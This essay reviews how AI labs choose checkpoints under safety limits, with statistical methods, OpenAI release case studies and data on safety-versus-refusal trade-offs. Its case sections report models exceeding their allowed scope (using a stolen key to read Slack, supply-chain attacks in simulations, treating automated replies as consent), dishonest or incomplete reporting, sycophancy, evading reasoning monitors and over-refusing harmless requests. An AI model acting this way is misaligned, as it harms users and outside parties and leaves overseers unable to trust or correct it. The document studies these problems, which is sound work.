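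The researchers tested the method on 10,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text from Llama 2 7B. All three versions of the method kept CVaR within the limit on new prompts, and the main version needed the fewest attempts per response. Stricter limits and less accurate graders required more attempts. However, the "human" ratings came from an automatic toxicity model, and the "automatic grader" was a deliberately biased copy of it. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics fairly but doesn't show whether the method controls harm as people judge it.

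If a capable checkpoint fails the limit on its own, a filter like this could bring it within the limit, but responses would be slower. The lab would have to treat the checkpoint and its filter as one candidate.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to the choice a lab faces. It compared 24 candidates, which combined six open models with two sets of standing instructions and two sampling settings. Three language models graded each response from 0 to 100, and disagreement between them lowered the score. The study aimed to find the candidate with the highest 10th-percentile score, which about 90% of its responses equal or exceed.

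The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum for each candidate's 10th-percentile score. It then tests these minimums on 2,500 fresh prompts, using Holm's method, and picks the candidate with the highest minimum that passes. With 95% confidence, every minimum that passes is correct. This assumes that the prompts are independent and that the researchers fixed the candidates and graders beforehand.

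| Way of choosing | Mean score | 10th percentile | No candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 82.4 | 49.6 | 0% |
| Based on Learn then Test, with a fixed minimum | 80.0 | 62.4 | 4.8% |
| StepCOPS with Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS with Holm | 78.6 | 65.1 | 2.4% |

Giving up 3.8 points of mean score raised the 10th percentile by 15.5 points, which looks like a very good trade. The candidate with the highest mean ranked only 18th of 24 on the 10th percentile. In SHARP, by contrast, models ranked in nearly the same order on the mean and the tail.

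But the choice of candidates probably explains much of the difference. The researchers included cautious instructions, which they expected to raise the tail and lower the mean, after they found no conflict between the two in an earlier trial with a few models from one family. Checkpoints from a single training run are more like the candidates in that earlier trial. A 10th percentile is also a poor measure of severe failures, which affect far fewer than one response in ten.

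StepCOPS as tested maximises the tail, so it is closer to maximin than to the compromise. Shihab and colleagues also describe a version that fixes a minimum and picks the candidate with the best mean among those that meet it. In simulated control tasks, maximising the tail lowered average performance by about 9%, and the version with a fixed minimum recovered most of that loss. We would expect this if a limit stops a lab from giving up average performance for safety it doesn't need, although the results are single estimates without margins of error.

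### A rule for choosing robot checkpoints

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, used a limit to choose between real checkpoints. Their models control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained each model to stop doing one prohibited task, such as putting a bottle on a rack, while still doing the other tasks it knew. A checkpoint qualified if it met two conditions:

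- It completed the prohibited task in at most 10% of trials.
- Its success rate on the other tasks fell by no more than ten percentage points from the original model's.

The researchers chose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success rate on the other tasks, and the earliest one if there was a tie.

If no checkpoint met both conditions, the researchers dropped the second and took the most capable checkpoint that met the first, which gives up capability but keeps the safety limit. If no checkpoint met the first condition either, they took the one that completed the prohibited task least often, however often that was, whereas a strict limit would have rejected them all.

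The second fallback makes sense in a study that needs a result for every training method, but not when choosing a checkpoint to release. It was almost certainly used, because on one group of tasks the checkpoints chosen for a rival training method still completed the prohibited task in 70% of ordinary trials.

The rule also compares the limit with the measured rate rather than with an upper bound on the true rate. The researchers chose checkpoints using only ten trials per task, so a checkpoint could complete the prohibited task once and still qualify, although the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 39%. Even with no completions, the bound would be 26%. Showing that the rate is below 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 trials with no completions.

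The checkpoints trained with the researchers' own method nevertheless did well on new trials, never completing the prohibited task from an ordinary start. The researchers then let the original model begin the task and handed control to the new one partway through. The new models completed the task in only 1.3% of these trials on average, but in 27.5% in one condition, which involved moving a bowl. The researchers couldn't have found this during selection because they had used only ordinary starts.

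### Arbitrary limits and near misses

Choosing the limit is a value judgement that statistics can't settle. The example's limit of 10 per 10,000 would allow 10,000 severe failures over ten million conversations, which few people would accept for anything truly severe. Converting a limit into an expected number of failures shows the lab what it is agreeing to. A weighted sum also requires a value judgement, and its weight is usually harder to interpret.

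A lab can require a candidate to be at least as safe as the current model instead of setting an absolute limit. The insulin algorithm used this kind of limit. Such a limit works well if the current model is acceptably safe, but otherwise it allows the same level of harm to continue.

Limits also treat nearly equal candidates very differently. With three failures instead of four, F's bound would have been 9.3, and it would have passed even under Bonferroni. One grading error could therefore decide which model millions of people use. Any rule has a point where the choice switches. Under a weighted sum, the two candidates are about equally good at that point, but under a limit they may not be. If F had scored 90 instead of 74, the lab would have given up 17 points of capability because of that one failure.

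More testing makes this less of a problem. A candidate whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 44% chance of passing a test on 10,000 conversations, even if it is the only candidate tested, but it would almost always pass with 100,000. The lab can plan in advance to collect more data on candidates that land near the limit, as long as it allows for the extra test when setting *δ*.

### Changed use and unmeasured harm

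Like forecasts of rare failures, these guarantees may not hold when the prompts change. Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the test prompts that resemble the new ones, but the lab must first know how the prompts have changed.

The guarantees can also fail if the test cases are not independent, even when use doesn't change. Shihab and colleagues tested a related method in the simulated control tasks that should have been right at least 95% of the time. It was right 95.7% of the time with independent cases, but only 83.9% when the cases were closely related pieces of the same recordings. A safety test made of many rewordings of a few prompts could have the same problem.

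A limit also does not prevent harms that nobody thought to measure, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. In the robot study, one rival method never completed the prohibited bottle task after taking over midway, so it would have passed any limit on completing that task. But it caused a physical incident, such as dropping the bottle, in 65% of those trials.

Choosing the most capable checkpoint that passes may make this worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a similar process, in which a system generates many responses, keeps those that pass an automatic safety check, and picks the one with the highest reward. It defines "safety hacking" as picking a response that passes the check but is unsafe. If unsafe responses tend to earn higher rewards, this process will favour the ones the check missed. The same could happen with checkpoints if the most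 capable ones are also the most harmful in ways the test misses.

A safety limit doesn't count unmeasured harm, which is a reason to change more than the prompts when retesting the winning checkpoint. Shihab and colleagues kept two families of graders out of the selection and used them only to check the results. A lab could do the same, and could also add people who look for failures that aren't on its list. Plain averages and weighted sums also miss unmeasured harm, so this gap isn't a reason to prefer them.

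## How release decisions have weighed averages against severe failures

Labs seldom explain why they released one model and held back another. OpenAI has disclosed enough about three of its decisions for outsiders to partly reconstruct them. It released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Each decision appears to have been between a finished candidate and the model already in service, rather than among many checkpoints from one run.

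### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, saved memories and recent data. By that Sunday, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

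Most of the evidence before the launch had favoured the update. OpenAI says its offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good, especially those of behaviour. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

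OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but released it because the trial users liked it. It now calls this the wrong decision. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The main problem was that OpenAI averaged users' approval, which was a biased measure of answer quality because people tend to like answers that flatter them. The bias was in the average itself, so a trial a hundred times larger would have given the same result with more confidence. Expected harm would have counted against the update only if someone had measured sycophancy, and maximin would have caught the problem only if sycophancy was among the scenarios considered.

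The update's training had the same bias. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating it had been trained to raise. MacDermott describes this problem with training on a test, which makes passing it much weaker evidence.

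It is harder than it seems in hindsight to say whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers, because the company doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease was very weak evidence of a problem. But waiting would have had little downside, because the existing version worked well and this was one of a series of updates. The possible harm from releasing the update was also large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a serious harm to one user in a million would have affected 500 people each week.

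Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. The new policy is closer to setting a safety limit than to choosing by average score, although the limit depends on judgement rather than a numerical threshold.

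### GPT-6 Astra did better on most tests and worse on one

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, argued that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also more capable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for Sol.

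The evidence on serious failures in ordinary work came from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The table compares the simulation's results with other test results in OpenAI's system card and a later result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks with a failure of level 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
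| Simulated coding tasks with a level 1 or 2 failure | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Harmful or unauthorised results in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Completed an attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The difference in serious failures, shown in the first row, is too large to be due to chance. If the failures are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. At the measured rates, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious failures instead of 1,350. Neither model reached level 4 (misbehaviour as part of a broader plan), but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one task in 18,000.

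OpenAI warns that employees' tasks are a limited guide to public use. Astra also did worse than Sol in one respect, searching more often for passwords and other credentials. In one level-3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without explicit permission in the conversation.

### Two figures for the same behaviour

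Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack systems outside a simulated hacking exercise. The exercises were difficult and seemed to offer internet access by accident. AISI had reason to run this test. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real outside targets when told only to complete a hacking evaluation.

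A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In AISI's simulations, Astra wrote such code for open-source projects and invented people to submit it. OpenAI's system card and AISI's own report give different rates for this behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the AISI report's main figures.

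| Source of the figure | Instructions to the model | Runs with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
| System card | Internet access explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |
| AISI report, main result | Original wording | – | 29.2% |
| AISI report, ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | Original wording | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| AISI report, same ten scenarios | Anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 | 8.2% |

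The 12.0% and the 29.2% must come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. The higher figure covers only completed attacks, so the inclusion of failed attempts can't explain the gap. The system card's figure seems, if anything, to cover a wider range of malicious actions. The scenarios, the wording or the model version may have changed. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Constantin's article explains the difference, so the figures can't be fully reconciled.

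The 29.2% is more useful for comparing models because AISI also reports a rate for Sol. GPT-5.5, the other OpenAI model AISI tested, never completed an attack, though on a smaller set of tests. Clearer instructions lowered the rate in both sets of figures. Ruling out internet access cut the rate in the system card to about a thirtieth, and clearer wording cut the rate in AISI's report to about a sixth.

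These rates don't estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in public use, because AISI picked situations likely to provoke the behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking. Astra may also have acted differently because it often suspected it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the results concerning. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) quotes him explaining that Astra's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even some targets it had stated were real.

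Astra's requests for permission are also a mixed sign. According to the system card, it asked before acting in 81% of cases, as a careful agent should. But the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as consent, even when it had noted that no human had written the message.

OpenAI's test with a forbidden shortcut ranked the two models in the opposite order, because Sol often attacked the shortcut and Astra never did. The results may differ because OpenAI's test had only two planted targets, while AISI's scenarios seemed to offer the whole internet. They may also differ because a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, and AISI's 29.2% counts finished attacks. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought the problem was solved.

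### Why releasing Astra was defensible

If OpenAI had held Astra back, people would have kept using Sol, which had about twice as many serious failures in simulated coding work. That is a good argument for the release. It holds if the decision is based on expected value and the simulated tasks are a fair guide to real use. It also holds under a safety limit that requires a new model to be at least as safe as the current one, as long as the limit applies to level-3 failures in coding.

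If the same limit applied to supply-chain attacks, Astra would fail it. The hacking scenario would also get the most weight under maximin, because one successful attack on widely used software could harm a great many people. A supporter of expected value can't dismiss that scenario either, and could defend the release only by arguing that such attacks would be very rare in practice or that OpenAI's safeguards would stop nearly all of them.

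OpenAI seems to have relied on both arguments. It released Astra with classifiers against harmful hacking and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model has tools. These safeguards may work well, but AISI's published rates are not evidence of this because the classifiers were off during its tests. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

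In its system card, OpenAI disclosed the 60 attacks in 499 runs, but in the shorter overview on launch day it left them out and described Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not add its caution about tests without failures to the system card until September 9.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards.

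Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported honestly on what it had done. The two failures are worse together because a user can often undo an unauthorised action, but only after learning about it.

This decision looks most like applying a safety limit with the option of releasing nothing, since extra capability did not make up for the failed tests. But it is also consistent with an expected-value comparison. GPT-6 Astra was already in service, so the only benefit of releasing its successor would have been the improvement over Astra, and OpenAI may have judged that benefit smaller than the added harm.

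Jackson's account gives no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. They also don't know whether OpenAI looked for a safer checkpoint from the same run. The company could have released one instead if it existed and was nearly as capable, but if every checkpoint had the same faults, only more training could have helped.

OpenAI has not always blocked a model that did worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. When it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, but said the absolute rates were low. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse by a larger margin. OpenAI may also have become stricter after its models attacked outside organisations. Without published rates, it is hard to tell which of these explains the different decisions.

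The company also kept the base model, the version from before post-training. Jackson reports that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the faults that stopped the release. This makes sense if the faults came mainly from post-training, which is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining, but it would be riskier if they came from pretraining. In their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues found that models from one pretraining run share most of their weak points, but they did not test deception or overstepping instructions.

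OpenAI continued with the rest of the GPT-6.1 series. On October 26 it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra with sections on respecting restrictions and deceiving users.

### What happened to the two faults in GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had said it would keep using the earlier base model, so the new model may share it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the system card's main safety findings, OpenAI found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly in agentic work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on what they had done. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this fault.

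OpenAI released a model that was still somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra at honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The company therefore can't have required a new model to be at least as good as the old one on every safety measure. A less strict rule might still be reasonable. Failing to report an obstacle is usually less harmful than inventing a result, and if a lab runs enough tests, a new model will look worse on at least one by chance.

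Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the results that stayed level. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder, and so reads similar scores as a sign that safety is falling behind. The worry is reasonable, but more written signs of recognising a test don't show how much that recognition changed the model's behaviour.

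### What the companies' frameworks require

Most thresholds in the labs' published frameworks concern what a model can do, not how often it fails. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached that level and was the first released model to reach High for self-improvement.

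Reaching one of these levels requires the company to add safeguards but doesn't stop a release. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover use inside the company. These requirements are very different from a limit on failure rates. A more capable model reaches more of the levels, and the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case that the risks are manageable before releasing it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Neither policy sets a maximum rate of severe failures per million conversations.

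Blocking evaluations are closer to a safety limit. OpenAI introduced new ones for alignment during Astra's development, and a model must go through them before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. Even then, OpenAI restricts its use for an initial period. OpenAI's description of this process doesn't include a pass mark, so outsiders can't check whether a model met the standard or whether the company changed it after seeing the results.

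None of the three companies seems to have published a rule for choosing among snapshots. System cards sometimes identify the version that produced a result, but they generally omit how many snapshots were considered. Readers would need that number to judge how much of the chosen snapshot's lead was luck.

A lab can also change a candidate's behaviour without picking another checkpoint, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants that all used the same checkpoint with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after getting access, and OpenAI then provided an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with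 all the safeguards in place had refused throughout, so the weakness was confined to one layer of protection.

### Whether companies should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. A company makes money by having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the cancellation. Even if OpenAI stays careful, a competitor might release a model that OpenAI would have held back. Jackson also criticises OpenAI for failing to contain its own agents and for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that the agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants regulation under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

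The argument about incentives doesn't require anyone at the company to be dishonest, because people who want to launch can give more weight to the favourable part of mixed evidence. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had encouraging user data and some vague doubts, and it gave more weight to the data.

The main reply is that the companies hold the evidence. OpenAI could compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 real tasks because its employees had created them. It also has the other checkpoints, the training records and the models' private reasoning. Outside testers see much less. Apollo Research, for example, could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra mentioned being tested. A regulator with so little access would have to trust the company's numbers or refuse models it couldn't assess.

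Public pressure could push regulators towards something like maximin, because people are more likely to blame them for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. Regulators would also have as much trouble as the company in measuring rare failures.

However, if companies hold the evidence, that is a better reason to make them share it than to let them decide alone. Outsiders have already found important problems. SecureBio's report led to a fix before release, and AISI found Astra attacking outside targets although OpenAI's own test had found no such attacks. OpenAI still released the model, and a regulator with a veto might not have blocked it either, because the same model had half as many serious failures in ordinary coding work.

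Under a more modest arrangement, the company would keep the decision but would have to set its limits before testing, and an outside body would check whether the chosen candidate met them. The company could still set a lax limit, but everyone could see it, and the company couldn't quietly loosen it for a model it wanted to release.

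## What is lost by giving up average capability

A company that sets a strict safety limit will sometimes have to release a weaker model than it could have. Users then get slightly worse answers in millions of conversations, in exchange for avoiding a small number of disasters. A lab can at least try to estimate the quantities that determine whether this is a good trade.

### The break-even point

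A safer candidate is worth choosing if

failures avoided × harm per failure > benefit lost

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with the model. The safer candidate's answers are worth one cent less per conversation on average, but it fails severely once per million conversations instead of twice.

- Benefit lost: 100 million × $0.01 = $1 million
- Failures avoided: 200 − 100 = 100
- Break-even harm: $1 million / 100 = $10,000 per failure

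The lab should pick the safer candidate if a severe failure costs more than $10,000 on average. The number of conversations cancels out, because the benefit lost and the failures avoided both grow with use. The break-even harm is simply the benefit lost per conversation divided by the difference in failure rates:

| Failures avoided per million conversations | 0.1 cents lost per conversation | 1 cent lost | 10 cents lost |
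|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

To use the table, a lab has to convert a gap in mean score into money. If a correct answer is worth a dollar more than a wrong one, one point of accuracy is worth one cent per conversation. Candidate A from the first section scored one point higher than candidate B but failed ten times as often, at one in 100,000. A is then the better choice only if a severe failure costs less than about $1,100.

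This applies the expected value rule to two candidates. Someone who thinks a severe failure should count for more than its cost can multiply the harm by a weight. A weight of 5 lowers the break-even harm in the main example from $10,000 to $2,000.

A company's break-even point may be much higher than society's, because other people bear much of the harm. If the company earns half of the benefit but pays for only a tenth of the harm, it will prefer the more capable candidate as long as a failure costs less than $50,000.

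Outsiders can seldom check the calculation, because companies rarely publish the inputs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they state the risk they will accept as severity multiplied by probability. It gave one developer's framework 0% on this and 0% on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept.

### When severity and failure rates are uncertain

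The lab should use the average harm per failure, which may be far from the typical harm. Suppose most failures cost $1,000, but a few are fatal and the lab counts a death as a loss of $10 million. The average then reaches the break-even figure of $10,000 when about one failure in 1,100 is fatal. If fatal failures are more common than that, the safer candidate is the better choice, even though nearly every failure costs far less than $10,000.

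The lab can't easily learn from experience whether the trade is worthwhile. If one failure in 1,100 is fatal, there is a 91% chance that none of the 100 avoided failures would have been. The lab would then have given up $1 million to prevent $100,000 of harm, and the decision would look like a mistake in hindsight.

Uncertainty about the failure rates can favour either candidate. If there is a 50% chance that the two are equally safe, the lab expects to avoid only 50 failures, and the break-even harm doubles to $20,000. This is a realistic worry because testing can't easily tell such low failure rates apart. Suppose instead that attackers have a 10% chance of finding a trick that raises the capable candidate's rate to 50 per million but doesn't work on the safer one. The lab then expects to avoid 580 failures, and the break-even harm falls to about $1,700.

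The lost benefit is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues found that the best-scoring checkpoint's lead over others from the same run was mostly luck, so a measured gap of one point may represent a much smaller real loss.

### Risk and needless refusals in finished models

One measurable drawback of caution is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) measured both over-refusal and risk in 26 models. Experienced testers wrote 500 prompts designed to trick a model into helping with weapons, political violence or crime, and paired each one with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, they paired a request for laboratory instructions for making a nerve agent with one for making aspirin.

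Each harmful prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response names the chemicals needed. Three language models judge the response, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions that a majority answers with a yes. These scores come from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
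|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.86 | 3.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Among the 26 models with both scores on the leaderboard, those with lower risk scores usually refused more harmless prompts (rank correlation about −0.78). But some models did worse than others on both measures. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro was riskier than Claude 4 Opus and also refused more harmless prompts, so a lab choosing between the two would give up nothing on this test by taking Claude 4 Opus.

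All of these models are now old, and the harmless prompts are on unusually sensitive subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 19 more of every 100 harmless prompts than Claude 4 Opus did. If one real conversation in 1,000 is about such a subject, that difference amounts to one extra refusal in about 5,000 conversations.

Other comparisons differ on how strong the trade-off is. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open models. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still answered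 11.70% of harmful ones unsafely.

The results may differ because several of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested gave almost no unsafe answers, which leaves little variation for over-refusal to explain. The prompts in FORTRESS are deliberate attempts to get past a model's defences, and the models' results on them vary much more. Either way, a correlation across models from many developers is weak evidence about how any particular pair will compare. A lab should first discard any candidate that another one beats on both measures, since this sacrifices nothing on either.

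### What extra safety training costs

The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from training a model further. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from two small Llama models to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They kept the roughly 2,400 prompts per model that sometimes, but not always, produced a harmful response. They then trained each model to imitate its own safe responses to the half of those prompts that had most often produced harmful ones. For comparison, they trained other versions on a random half.

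On the main test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.5% to 2–3% for the larger model and from 20.1% to about 1% for the smaller one. However, the models also learned to refuse harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, such as those framed as role-play, more often. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 14–22% to 74–94%, and the rate for plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Training on ordinary prompts instead of jailbreak examples hardly changed the rate for plain harmless prompts, so the jailbreak examples caused that increase.

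The researchers then alternated the jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes and helpful answers to them. This brought refusals of lookalikes down to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, and let through 2 to 6 percentage points more attacks. These are the larger model's results with the hardest jailbreak prompts:

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
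|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Mixed with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, the rest are harmless requests, and a needless refusal costs the user 10 cents. In a million conversations, the mixed version stops about six more attacks than the original and adds about 98,000 needless refusals, which is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about $1,500 of harm. The version trained only on jailbreak prompts stops three more attacks than the mixed version and adds another 177,000 refusals, which is worthwhile only if an attack does more than $5,900 of harm. In this example, stopping each extra attack costs more in the second step than in the first, so a lab that wants some extra caution can choose the mixed version.

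A developer can also remove dangerous skills instead of training the model to refuse. Before its open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, still far more than the 33.3% solved by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

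The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It therefore seems to have kept its ordinary coding ability, but Constantin gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so the loss of general capability is unknown. The safety gain is also hard to judge, because reducing the success rate from 90.5% to 81% may hardly slow an attacker who can try many targets.

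### Evidence that safety and capability can both improve

In *STAR-1* (2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues made models much safer with little loss of reasoning ability. They fine-tuned five open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on only 1,000 examples. In each example, a model works through a written safety policy before answering a harmful request. Average safety scores rose by 40 percentage points. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by −1.2, −3.0, −1.1, −1.4 and +1.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

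The losses are small enough that some could be due to chance. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves a model's average by two thirds of a point. The original models were also quite unsafe, which left a lot of room for improvement. The safety gain was 54.5 points for the smallest and least safe model and 27.7 for the largest and safest, so a lab starting from a well-trained checkpoint should expect less. Reasoning tests also wouldn't detect the kind of over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues found.

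That loss seems to depend heavily on the method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that its technique improved safety and refused almost no harmless requests, while a rival technique often refused 10% or more of them.

Safety and helpfulness have also improved together between generations of commercial models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful with legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. The safety score measures whether a response stays within policy, so a model can score well by answering safely instead of refusing. These results don't rule out a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, because Astra differed from its predecessors in many other ways and a less cautious version might have been more helpful still.

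Plaut found a consistent trade-off in simulated tool use, but also that safety training mostly lasts. Plaut measured the share of its effect that remained after further training for helpfulness:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

The average was 84%. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived later safety training. A lab may therefore do better to train for safety first, though Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

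The tasks didn't force a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much larger. Guessing the dose is helpful but unsafe, while a model that uses its tools to find the right dose before updating the record can get full marks on both measures. GPT-5.1 was both safer and more helpful than most of the models Plaut tested, but training the smaller models on examples from it and other models did not teach them to be both safe and helpful.

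### Choosing a checkpoint or training a new one

Most of these experiments measure what is lost by changing a model, not by choosing among existing ones. Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Plaut compared models before and after extra training. Knight and colleagues compared finished models from different companies. None of these studies measured what a lab gives up by choosing a safer checkpoint from a single training run.

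Choosing a safer checkpoint probably gives up less average capability than extra training could, because checkpoints from one run are usually close in capability. The gain in safety is probably smaller too, since they tend to share weak points. Extra training can change a model much more, for better or worse, and it adds computing costs and delay.

A lab can combine the two by treating the model from each stage of safety training as a new candidate. The three versions in the table above would then be candidates, and the lab could use the break-even calculation to choose among them.

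### Benefits that users never receive

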